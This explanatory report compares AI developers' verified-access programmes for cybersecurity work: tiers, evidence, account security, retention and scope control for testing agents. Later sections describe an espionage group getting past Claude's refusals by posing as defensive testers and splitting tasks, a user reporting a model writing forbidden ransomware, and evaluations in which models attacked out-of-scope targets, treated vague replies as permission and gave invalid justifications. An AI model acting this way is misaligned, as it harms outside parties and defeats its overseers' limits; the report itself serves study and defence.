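Account security makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account. OpenAI can check part of it directly, because a hardware key sends signed information about its model when the user registers it. Anthropic keeps an organisation's workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, but relies on the organisation's own attestation for background checks and company-controlled devices.

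Authorisation distinguishes the hospital's tester from the criminal, but developers check it least. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It does not list this confirmation among the evidence it wants from outside testing firms, although these firms attack other people's systems. Help Net Security reports that the programme's rules still allow participants to test only systems they have permission to assess. OpenAI requires approved users to agree to a policy against dual-use work without proper authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". On their help pages, neither company asks for the contract behind each test.

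### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program was free and had a single level, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. The table gives the rules from the help page that Anthropic updated on 6 October. In the table, multi-factor authentication (MFA) means logging in with a second proof of identity besides a password, and an API key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a login.

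| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and validating vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans |
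| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of offensive security work | The same basic checks, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | MFA, and API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant MFA, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
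| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |
| US government | No stated role | No stated role | Reviews every applicant together with Anthropic |

The proof that Anthropic wants for Red Team Access depends on the applicant.

| Applicant | What to provide |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for 12 months; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that each test has advance approval; and one of the following: certified testers, public work or a redacted internal report |
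| Testing firm | One of the following in the firm's own name: a recent CVE credit, authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams) or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller firm with none of those | A business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
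| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

Under these requirements, a testing firm may need only one recent CVE credit, but a company that wants to attack its own systems has to document its security programme, team and approval process. Anthropic warns that it may still turn down an applicant who meets the requirements in a row of the table, so the table shows only the minimum.

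The seat limits could cause trouble for a large testing firm. Every administrator of the organisation counts as a seat, and if the total exceeds the limit, all of the organisation's workspaces lose their relaxed safeguards until the total is back within the limit. A firm already using all 75 seats could therefore interrupt every test in progress by appointing one more administrator. The firm can give seats only to people on the team named in its application, though it doesn't have to reapply when someone joins that team.

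From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense Access members to use phishing-resistant MFA, which prevents a fake login page from capturing anything an attacker could reuse. Members will also have to give up long-lived API keys, which anyone who copies them can use until they expire. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and gets a short-lived credential. A bank with a cloud engineering team may already work this way, but a small hospital that calls Claude from a few old scripts would have to rewrite them.

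The help page tells applicants for the two higher tiers to replace their API keys every seven days, but its setup instructions require them to turn the keys off. Applicants would be safer planning to do without the keys.

An organisation doesn't qualify for Specialized Access just by running a critical system, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators. Anthropic is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, inside and outside the United States. Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use, while newcomers doing the same work need the full review, for which Anthropic sets no target.

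### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's programme began with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also mentioned an invite-only route for researchers who needed more permissive models. The table shows the current rules, including those for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that even Red customers need further approval to use.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
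|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults, organisations and governments | Business and enterprise organisations | Organisations that already have Red |
| Verification | An identity check for individuals; organisations may go through a company-level review | A company-level review, separate from the one for Blue | A further approval for this model |
| Account security | Advanced Account Security and a hardware key for individuals; a separate process for organisations | A separate process for organisations | Also a list of approved network addresses from which requests may come |

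OpenAI doesn't publish a list of accepted certificates or a target for decisions. It says it considers identity, trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI's login rules for individuals are stricter than those in Anthropic's lowest tier. Individuals must turn on a setting that disables passwords and makes account recovery harder to abuse, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. They also need at least one physical key that meets FIDO2, a standard for signing in with cryptography instead of a password. The key's secret never leaves the device, and the key works only with the genuine website, so a user fooled by a fake login page can't give away anything an attacker could use to sign in. OpenAI requires two secure sign-in methods in total, and the second can be a passkey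 on a phone.

OpenAI announced in August that all individual accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, but its help page now gives existing individual users until 1 October to meet the requirements or lose access.

The rule can also lock users out of their accounts. Someone who loses all her sign-in methods can begin account recovery with a saved recovery key, but then has to wait 48 hours. An incident responder could easily miss the most important part of an investigation in that time, so a backup sign-in key is close to essential. If she has lost her recovery keys too, she may never get back into the account, because OpenAI doesn't let its support staff bypass the setting.

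OpenAI's hardware-key rule still applies to members of a Business workspace if their Blue approval is individual. But OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security on accounts that an enterprise manages or whose email domain a company has claimed. People who apply as individuals from these accounts can't use them to meet the requirement and have to ask their employer to apply instead.

OpenAI has also narrowed who can get Red. Its August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. The later help page says individuals can't apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception.

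### Three applicants

Anthropic would probably give Defense Access to a bug bounty hunter who works alone and has a public profile and several CVE credits, since individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The programme counts her bounty work as internal use, even though she tests other companies' systems, provided she follows each bounty's rules. She can't apply for Red Team Access, the tier that covers exploit development. Claude can therefore help her validate a flaw, but she may be blocked when the proof becomes a full exploit.

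She could register a company, but it would need a recent CVE credit in its own name, and her existing credits are presumably under her own. The route for smaller firms requires a year of registration and two certified testers. The company would also have to attest to background checks and outbound network controls, which Anthropic designed for teams.

With OpenAI, she can apply for Blue if she is an adult in a supported region, has an eligible paid plan and buys a suitable key, but she is not eligible for Red. Her exclusion from Red matters more for OpenAI's newest models, because Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

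A testing firm that opened six months ago can't use Anthropic's route for smaller firms until its registration is a year old, even if its staff are excellent. To get Red Team Access sooner, it needs one of the four proofs for established firms. A CVE credit is probably the quickest, because its testers can earn one by finding and reporting a new flaw under the firm's name. Until it qualifies, the firm could get Defense Access and use it for incident response or malware analysis, but not for the penetration tests it sells.

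Even with Red Team Access, the firm couldn't immediately use Claude's relaxed safeguards on the hospital's server. Work for clients needs a separate approval, and Anthropic aims to decide on those requests in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before requesting that approval, the target times for the two reviews add up to about three weeks. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late, so the hospital's test might be over before the firm has both approvals.

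OpenAI doesn't publish a minimum age for firms, so the new company could apply for Red immediately. It would still have to meet OpenAI's rules about client work.

The hospital's own security team has the easiest application because it can prove that the hospital exists and it protects systems that the hospital owns. Anthropic aims to approve Defense Access in two days, and an administrator submits one application for the whole organisation. With OpenAI, an administrator can apply for Blue, and the staff don't need to meet the hardware-key rule for individuals. Two days is a long time during a ransomware attack, so the hospital should apply in advance.

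The hospital should consider which Claude plan it applies from, because approval on a Team plan relaxes the safeguards for every user, including the receptionist who uses Claude to write letters. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator can restrict the change to the security staff.

Red Team Access would suit the hospital only if it had its own red team. As a critical infrastructure operator, it could show a legal security obligation instead of an ISO certificate, but it would also need a listing in its sector's registry. Most hospitals probably hire outside firms for red teaming, and Anthropic wants those firms to apply themselves.

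### Firms that work for clients

By default, Anthropic's programme covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers, and serving customers without it is grounds for removal. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that they have reviewed, such as a report. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
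- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive tools only, and it has to be able to retain the data.
- In an unconstrained product, customers can give Claude their own instructions. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

A traditional penetration test fits the managed-service category well. But a company can't currently sell an automated hacking agent with relaxed safeguards for clients to instruct and use on their own networks.

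OpenAI's rules are less clear for testing firms. Daybreak customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which sounds like penetration testing. But OpenAI also says that Daybreak is for internal use only and that customers can't use it for their own customers. A firm could read this as a ban on giving clients access to the model or on using it in client work at all. A firm would be safer applying through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, covers security products, managed services and customer engagements.

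Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a greater risk that they will pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. This is reasonable for a company that builds hacking tools for intelligence agencies, but it could also count against one that protects a police force's computers from ransomware.

### Location, privacy and data retention

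Daybreak isn't available in every region. If Daybreak is unavailable to an account, OpenAI says it can't approve the user under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Someone in an unsupported region therefore can't use Daybreak, even with a long record of reporting flaws.

Anthropic considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, and the risk that others could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give them access. For example, a government might order a local company to hand over its login. An honest security team can do little about this risk, because it comes from the laws and politics of the team's country. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the US lifted export controls on the model.

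The identity check itself put off the engineer whose repair Claude blocked in November, and others may have more pressing reasons to object. A researcher who exposes spyware used by her own government may not want any company to hold a record linking her name to that work. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym face an additional problem, because Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying, and their best evidence would be under the pseudonym.

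Anonymous access would largely defeat the purpose of verification, because a criminal with a pseudonym looks much like a researcher with one. Both companies could instead accept the word of a trusted third party, such as a bug bounty platform that already knows who the researcher is. But the platform would then be responsible for the identity check and would have to tell the developer if the researcher misused the model.

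Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. Before October, an API customer with zero data retention could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Under the new rules, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption in the programme, but only for internal use. This doesn't help testing firms much, because client work isn't internal use.

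Anthropic plans to ease the problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security reported in October that Anthropic expected to launch it later in the autumn. For now, customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, can join the programme only if they have a retention exemption. The programme normally requires human review of safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support.

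Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change whether a customer has zero retention. To use GPT-6 Cyber, however, zero-retention customers must set up an extra arrangement that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

### The Daybreak Blue error

Approved users can also lose access because of the developer's mistake. After introducing the Blue tier on 10 August, OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks. It corrected the fault and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. On its help page, OpenAI says the error was its own, apologises and invites affected users to reapply. It judges new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee that it will restore access.

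In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing approved access after having it for more than a month. In a second thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, apparently the same person reports using the same account, email address and subscription as before. The user hesitated to verify again for fear of creating another problem.

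The fear was justified. By the user's account, OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault, said it affected a limited number of people and recommended applying again. The new check failed, either because the user's identity couldn't be verified or because the account was ineligible. Support then said it couldn't restore the old result or change the new one, which it called "definitive".

It isn't clear which of the two results was wrong. The fault may have let people pass who should have failed, in which case the second check was correct and the user had relaxed safeguards by mistake for a month. Or the user may have qualified all along and then failed for some unrelated reason. OpenAI's wording fits either explanation, and its support staff don't give details about the checks behind a result.

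The user's story is unconfirmed, but OpenAI's published rules make this outcome possible. People can appeal an account suspension and explain their work to a reviewer. Someone who fails verification can try again if the system offers another attempt, but support can't override the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. This is better, particularly for those with new evidence, but applicants who don't know why they failed still have to guess what to change.

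### Broad or selective access

The two companies started from different ideas about who should get the strongest models. In April 2026, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that every team needed to be able to secure its systems and that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argued that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who had given more reason to trust them. In principle, this lets anyone apply under the same rules, including a hospital that AI companies would be unlikely to choose as a partner.

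OpenAI's main reason is that it expects attackers to use AI on a large scale and thinks defenders have less and less time to prepare. Criminals attack organisations of every size, so a programme that reaches only large companies would leave most targets unprepared.

Anthropic first gave access to a small group. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Project Glasswing gave the makers of critical software time to fix flaws in it before similar models became widely available or reached criminals. When it expanded the project, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving a small group access can protect many more people outside it. If the maker of the hospital's file-transfer software finds and fixes a flaw, the hospital benefits without access to the model, as long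 as it installs the patch.

But the software maker can't find the password that a hospital technician left on an unprotected server. The hospital has to look for such mistakes itself or pay someone to, and selective access doesn't help it.

The head start may also have been short. One month after Glasswing began, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 seemed nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI restricted the least guarded version to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, so criminals didn't necessarily gain the same ability. Still, a developer has less reason to keep honest defenders waiting for a model if a competitor can nearly match it in a month.

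Another objection is that selective access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. If two firms bid for the hospital's contract and only one has an approved model, that firm can probably offer a faster or cheaper test. It may then win more work and collect evidence that makes its next application easier, while the new firm has to wait until it has been registered for a year.

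Axios makes this criticism of both companies, and rightly includes OpenAI. OpenAI's April rollout of its more permissive model started with vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported similar limits on Astra. Published criteria can reduce favouritism, but OpenAI's include the applicant's ability to strengthen the security ecosystem, which leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence is more specific, so a rejected firm can at least see what it lacks.

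Broad access also has risks. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards are more dangerous, both because people may misuse them and because the models may act against their users' intentions. A larger programme also gives attackers more accounts to steal and the developer less time to examine each applicant. A developer learns much less about an applicant from an automated identity check than about a partner from meeting its security staff.

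Alex Goller of the security company Illumio thinks the argument about access misses the more important controls. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, that the two tiers were a good first step and that Blue filled the gap that had hampered Hugging Face's responders. But he argued that users have to see what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach, and that they can enforce this only in their own infrastructure. Illumio sells products that limit access within networks, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He is right that these limits contain an approved agent's mistakes, which an identity check does not.

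By autumn, the companies' practice had moved away from their original positions. Anthropic had opened its Mythos models to individuals, while OpenAI reserved its specialised cyber models almost entirely for organisations. Both companies now keep their lowest level of access fairly open and select who gets the highest.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. It considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to get a list of flaws and suggested patches from a Mythos 5 scan of their own code, without instructing the model themselves. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products. The hospital could benefit from such a product without passing a cyber verification check itself.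 Its tester couldn't do her job this way, because she has to tell the model what to attack and respond to what it finds.

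## What approval unlocks and what is still checked

Suppose a developer has approved the testing firm, and the firm's tester asks again for an exploit against the hospital's file-transfer server. The response she gets depends partly on how the developer relaxes its safeguards for approved users. The developer can loosen or switch off the classifiers around a general model, or train a separate model that refuses less.

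### Looser classifiers and more permissive models

Switching off the classifiers doesn't change what the model learned to refuse in training. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse fewer high-risk, dual-use requests.

In August 2026, OpenAI published an internal test that helps separate the two. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

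| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Sol refused about 98% of these requests even without its classifiers. The classifiers could affect only the few requests Sol would otherwise have answered, so removing them raised the completion rate by half a percentage point. Training made a far larger difference than the classifiers did. When OpenAI asked for the Mac program that bypasses the password store, Sol refused with and without its classifiers, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

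OpenAI created the test to measure how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, so it presumably chose requests that general models tend to refuse. That makes the test a poor guide to everyday defensive work, where the classifiers may be the main obstacle. In a hypothetical case, incident responders ask what 100 malicious scripts do. The model alone would explain 95 of them, but a classifier blocks 20 of those, leaving 75. Turning off the classifier would raise the total to 95, and a more permissive model could then add at most five. OpenAI's announcement gives no comparable figure for Blue.

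The 2.0% doesn't apply to all exploit development either. In ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. So Sol does write some very advanced exploits. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may be that the benchmark has no live target, since OpenAI's example of work that Sol still refuses is penetration testing of production systems.

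A more permissive model isn't always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol in another benchmark at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower on finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. A vulnerability researcher whose requests Sol accepts might do better with Blue.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the model completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so there were probably about 20. This comparison can't separate the two methods, because OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards in place under Blue, though it says it is working to change that.

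The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is strongest for exploit development, because incident responders and malware analysts can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals under Blue.

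A developer can loosen its classifiers for one customer and tighten them again the next day, whereas a permissive model needs its own training and testing. Anthropic's programme adjusts the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by customer tier, and the help page lists no separate model for security work.

### Why approved users still meet blocks

Anthropic still bans approved users from activities such as extortion. Approval changes only the company's cyber safeguards, so its biology safeguards could still block an incident responder investigating a break-in at a vaccine laboratory.

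Approved users still run into blocks on permitted work. Some are classifier errors, which Anthropic says it is still reducing, and others are refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI says its safeguards may also stop a request that is too ambiguous to complete safely. A tester might describe her contract to clarify the request, but statements like this seemed to make refusals more likely in Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders.

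A wrong setting can have the same effect. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6.1 Terra only for Red customers, and each API request must specify Daybreak. If a request omits it or uses the Chat Completions interface, Terra applies its standard safeguards. An ordinary reply doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. Anthropic's API customers similarly get nothing from approval until an administrator assigns the programme to a workspace.

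A tester could therefore blame the model for a fault in her firm's software. If firms recorded their refusals, as Talos suggests, they would need to record these settings too.

Users who think OpenAI has wrongly blocked them can contact support. OpenAI asks them to give a brief, redacted description of the task and say whether they own the systems or have permission to test them. It tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless support specifically asks. This protects third parties, but support staff have little more than the user's word that they have permission.

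Safeguards can also let through work that approved users aren't supposed to do. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Graham Helton describes joining Anthropic's programme in April. Claude Code had blocked him when he asked it to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. A few days after he applied, Anthropic approved him for dual-use work but told him he still couldn't do things like write ransomware. Helton reports that Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him, and he concluded that the ban was more a suggestion than a hard control.

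This is one person's test, and Helton doesn't say whether the program worked. He also doesn't report making the same request before he was a member, so approval may not be why it succeeded. Anthropic has since changed both the tiers and the models they cover. But if his account is right, neither the model's training nor the remaining classifiers stopped something that Anthropic had expressly excluded. A developer that loosens its classifiers to allow exploits still has to block related work that it prohibits, which can involve very similar code.

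### An approved tester and an unapproved machine

A developer approves a person or organisation to use certain models from certain accounts, but doesn't approve the targets they test. OpenAI states that its programme "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope", so the testing firm has to configure these itself.

Suppose the hospital's contract covers the hospital's own servers and workstations, and the tester tells her agent this. The hospital also has a permanent network link to a neighbouring clinic, which sends it scans. The agent captures a password on the file-transfer server, finds a machine that might accept it and prepares to log in. The machine belongs to the clinic, which never agreed to a test, but to the agent it looks like any other computer on the network. The developer's safeguards are unlikely to stop the login, because moving between machines is a normal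 part of the work the developer has approved.

The contract can prevent some of this confusion. If it covers "the hospital's network", the agent could reasonably include a machine it reached over the hospital's link. A list of addresses would exclude the clinic, and the firm can turn the list into rules for software to enforce.

In Codex, the firm can enforce such rules with a permission profile, which limits the agent to the systems and actions the firm has authorised. If the clinic's machine isn't in the profile, the agent shouldn't be able to connect to it directly, even if it has misread the contract.

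The firm can also have a separate reviewer check each tool call against the list before it runs. OpenAI advises customers to deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them, and keep a log. It also tells them to "fail closed", meaning the agent stops if the reviewer is unavailable.

Codex's own reviewer, auto-review, checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block those that pose a significant risk of destructive behaviour. Logging in to the clinic's machine destroys nothing, so auto-review might allow it. OpenAI lets organisations customise the review policy, and the firm would be wise to add the contract's list of addresses.

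If the reviewer pauses the login, the tester can look up the address, see that it isn't in the contract and phone the hospital. This works less well if the agent asks her about every command, because by the afternoon she will probably be approving them without reading them. The firm could have the agent ask only about new machines and risky actions.

Network limits can stop the login even if the agent and its reviewer both misjudge it. The firm can set its firewall to allow connections only to addresses in the contract. But once the agent is running commands on the hospital's file-transfer server, its login to the clinic starts there and doesn't pass through the firm's firewall. The hospital would have to block it, perhaps by closing the link to the clinic during the test.

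A test went wrong in July 2026 partly because the network didn't enforce the test's scope. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and it hadn't explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it. It had also disabled the cyber classifiers to measure capabilities without them. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. In the same incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software it relies on.

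*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that compaction messages, which summarize and replace the earlier part of a long session, played a part in the incident. A summary could easily leave out a detail of the contract, so the firm should also keep the scope outside the conversation, such as in the permission profile and the reviewer's policy.

OpenAI also recommends running security work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. This suits a researcher attacking a copy of the software in a laboratory. The hospital, however, is paying for a test of its live network, so its tester can isolate her own machine but can't keep the agent away from production systems. A sandbox may also reveal more than its owner intends. When AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one, the agent identified the institute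 by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

If the agent logs in to the clinic anyway, the tester has to stop it, save the log and tell the hospital. She should rely on the log more than on the agent's explanation. When AISI's investigators asked models whether the target of an attack was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than the other models. Her approval won't excuse the login, because OpenAI's rules also forbid exceeding the owner's permission.

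### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent may also attack an outside target even when its user has given it a clear scope and has no bad intent. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of Astra in simulated hacking challenges with its cyber classifiers off. In 29% of runs, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the challenge, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked such behaviour, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. Adding a line saying that anything not listed was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49. Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs in these scenarios and always got the same automated instruction to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission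 in 44% of runs. Astra may have acted this way partly because it recognised the simulation, and OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. But Red customers use Astra with reduced refusals, so they should state explicitly that anything not listed is out of scope and make sure that only a person can answer an agent's request for permission.

AISI considers sandboxing and monitoring increasingly important for this reason. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it also warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

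Developers can also train models to stay within their scope. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT-6 Cyber*, presents this as one of the new model's main improvements. In OpenAI's tests without the prompt it uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting out-of-scope services 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The failure rate therefore fell from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400. With the prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting out-of-scope services in every test.

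These results come from the developer, OpenAI, whose earlier claims about Astra are a reason for caution. In September, OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reported that it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Less than a month later, Souly and colleagues found that Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol in AISI's test scenarios. The two findings could both be right, because AISI designed its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, while most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone. A stalled penetration test is much more like AISI's scenarios than like most coding tasks.

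### Monitoring approved users

Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the rules that require banks to know their customers. A bank checks a customer's identity when it opens an account, but it also learns what the customer normally does and watches high-risk customers more closely. Developers likewise keep monitoring the users they approve.

The data retention and human review that Anthropic normally requires can help an honest user. A reviewer who reads the whole session may find the scope of the contracted work at the beginning and a draft report at the end, which a single flagged command would not reveal.

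Separate workspaces make unusual activity easier to notice. Anthropic doesn't let API customers turn on the programme in their default workspace, and OpenAI excludes default API projects from Daybreak. Anthropic also advises organisations to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give relaxed access only to staff who need it. If the testing firm follows this advice, an exploit is normal in the red team's workspace but deserves a closer look in the workspace used for invoices. Someone who broke into the invoicing workspace also wouldn't get the relaxed safeguards.

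OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from approved network addresses, so a thief who steals the firm's credentials can't use them from his own connection. The same restriction may block the tester when she works at the hospital, unless she sends her traffic through the firm's network. The Vanguard USA adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

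Developers can also take access away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's account-level suspensions also apply to approved users.

Individuals can also lose Daybreak approval over their account security, for example by removing their only hardware key. Even after registering a new key, the user has to verify her identity again and pass another review to regain access. If she is halfway through a week-long test, she may have to finish by hand or with another model. A testing firm would be unwise to promise a client work that it can do only with one AI developer's approval.

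### What customers give up, and how they could keep more

Data retention is harder for a testing firm to accept than for most customers. The log of the hospital's test could contain captured passwords, a map of the network and working exploits for flaws the hospital hasn't patched. As long as the developer keeps the log, the hospital has to trust the developer's security as well as the firm's, and it may not agree to that. The Vanguard USA relays a CyberScoop report that customers can still opt out of having their Daybreak usage train OpenAI's models, but opting out doesn't remove the log.

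OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. Its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, so they can miss a harmful pattern that develops over a long task. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August, to find such patterns without letting its staff read the content:

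1. The customer's prompts and the model's responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. Its staff can't read the content unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

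Anthropic plans a similar storage option in its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

OpenAI's arrangement would be clearly better for the hospital than ordinary retention, because nobody at OpenAI could read about the hospital's unpatched flaws. But it could make a mistaken flag harder to correct, because an alert that mentions only high-severity exploit development fits the tester as well as it fits a criminal. The tester could clear up the mistake by sharing the log, but that would reveal what the arrangement was meant to keep private, and she would presumably need the hospital's consent. If OpenAI treated a refusal to share as suspicious, it would penalise firms whose clients insist on confidentiality.

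She might be able to share less. The contract's list of addresses and a record of the machines her agent contacted would show whether the agent had stayed within scope, without describing any of the hospital's security flaws. OpenAI would still have to confirm with the hospital that the contract was real.

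## How attackers can obtain or imitate verified access

Attackers can tell a model they are defenders, get approved under a false or borrowed identity, or steal an approved account. They can also reach the model through a partner's systems, abuse access they obtained honestly, or buy access from someone who has it. Most documented cases involve ordinary AI accounts or older security tools, because verified access is new.

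### False claims in the prompt

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

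Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to be employees of legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was helping with a defensive test. Claude had no way to check this story and acted on it. The operators also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days. The group's tools would not have exposed it, because they were mostly the open-source programs that penetration testers use. Its targets were more revealing, because GTG-1002 attacked unrelated companies and government agencies in several countries at once, while the hospital's tester has one client and a list of addresses. But a large testing firm also has many clients, so a monitor needs information about the customer to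 interpret this pattern.

With verified access, the developer checks who the user is outside the conversation, so an unverified user who tells the GTG-1002 story today doesn't get the relaxed safeguards. But an approved user can still lie about whether the target's owner agreed to a test.

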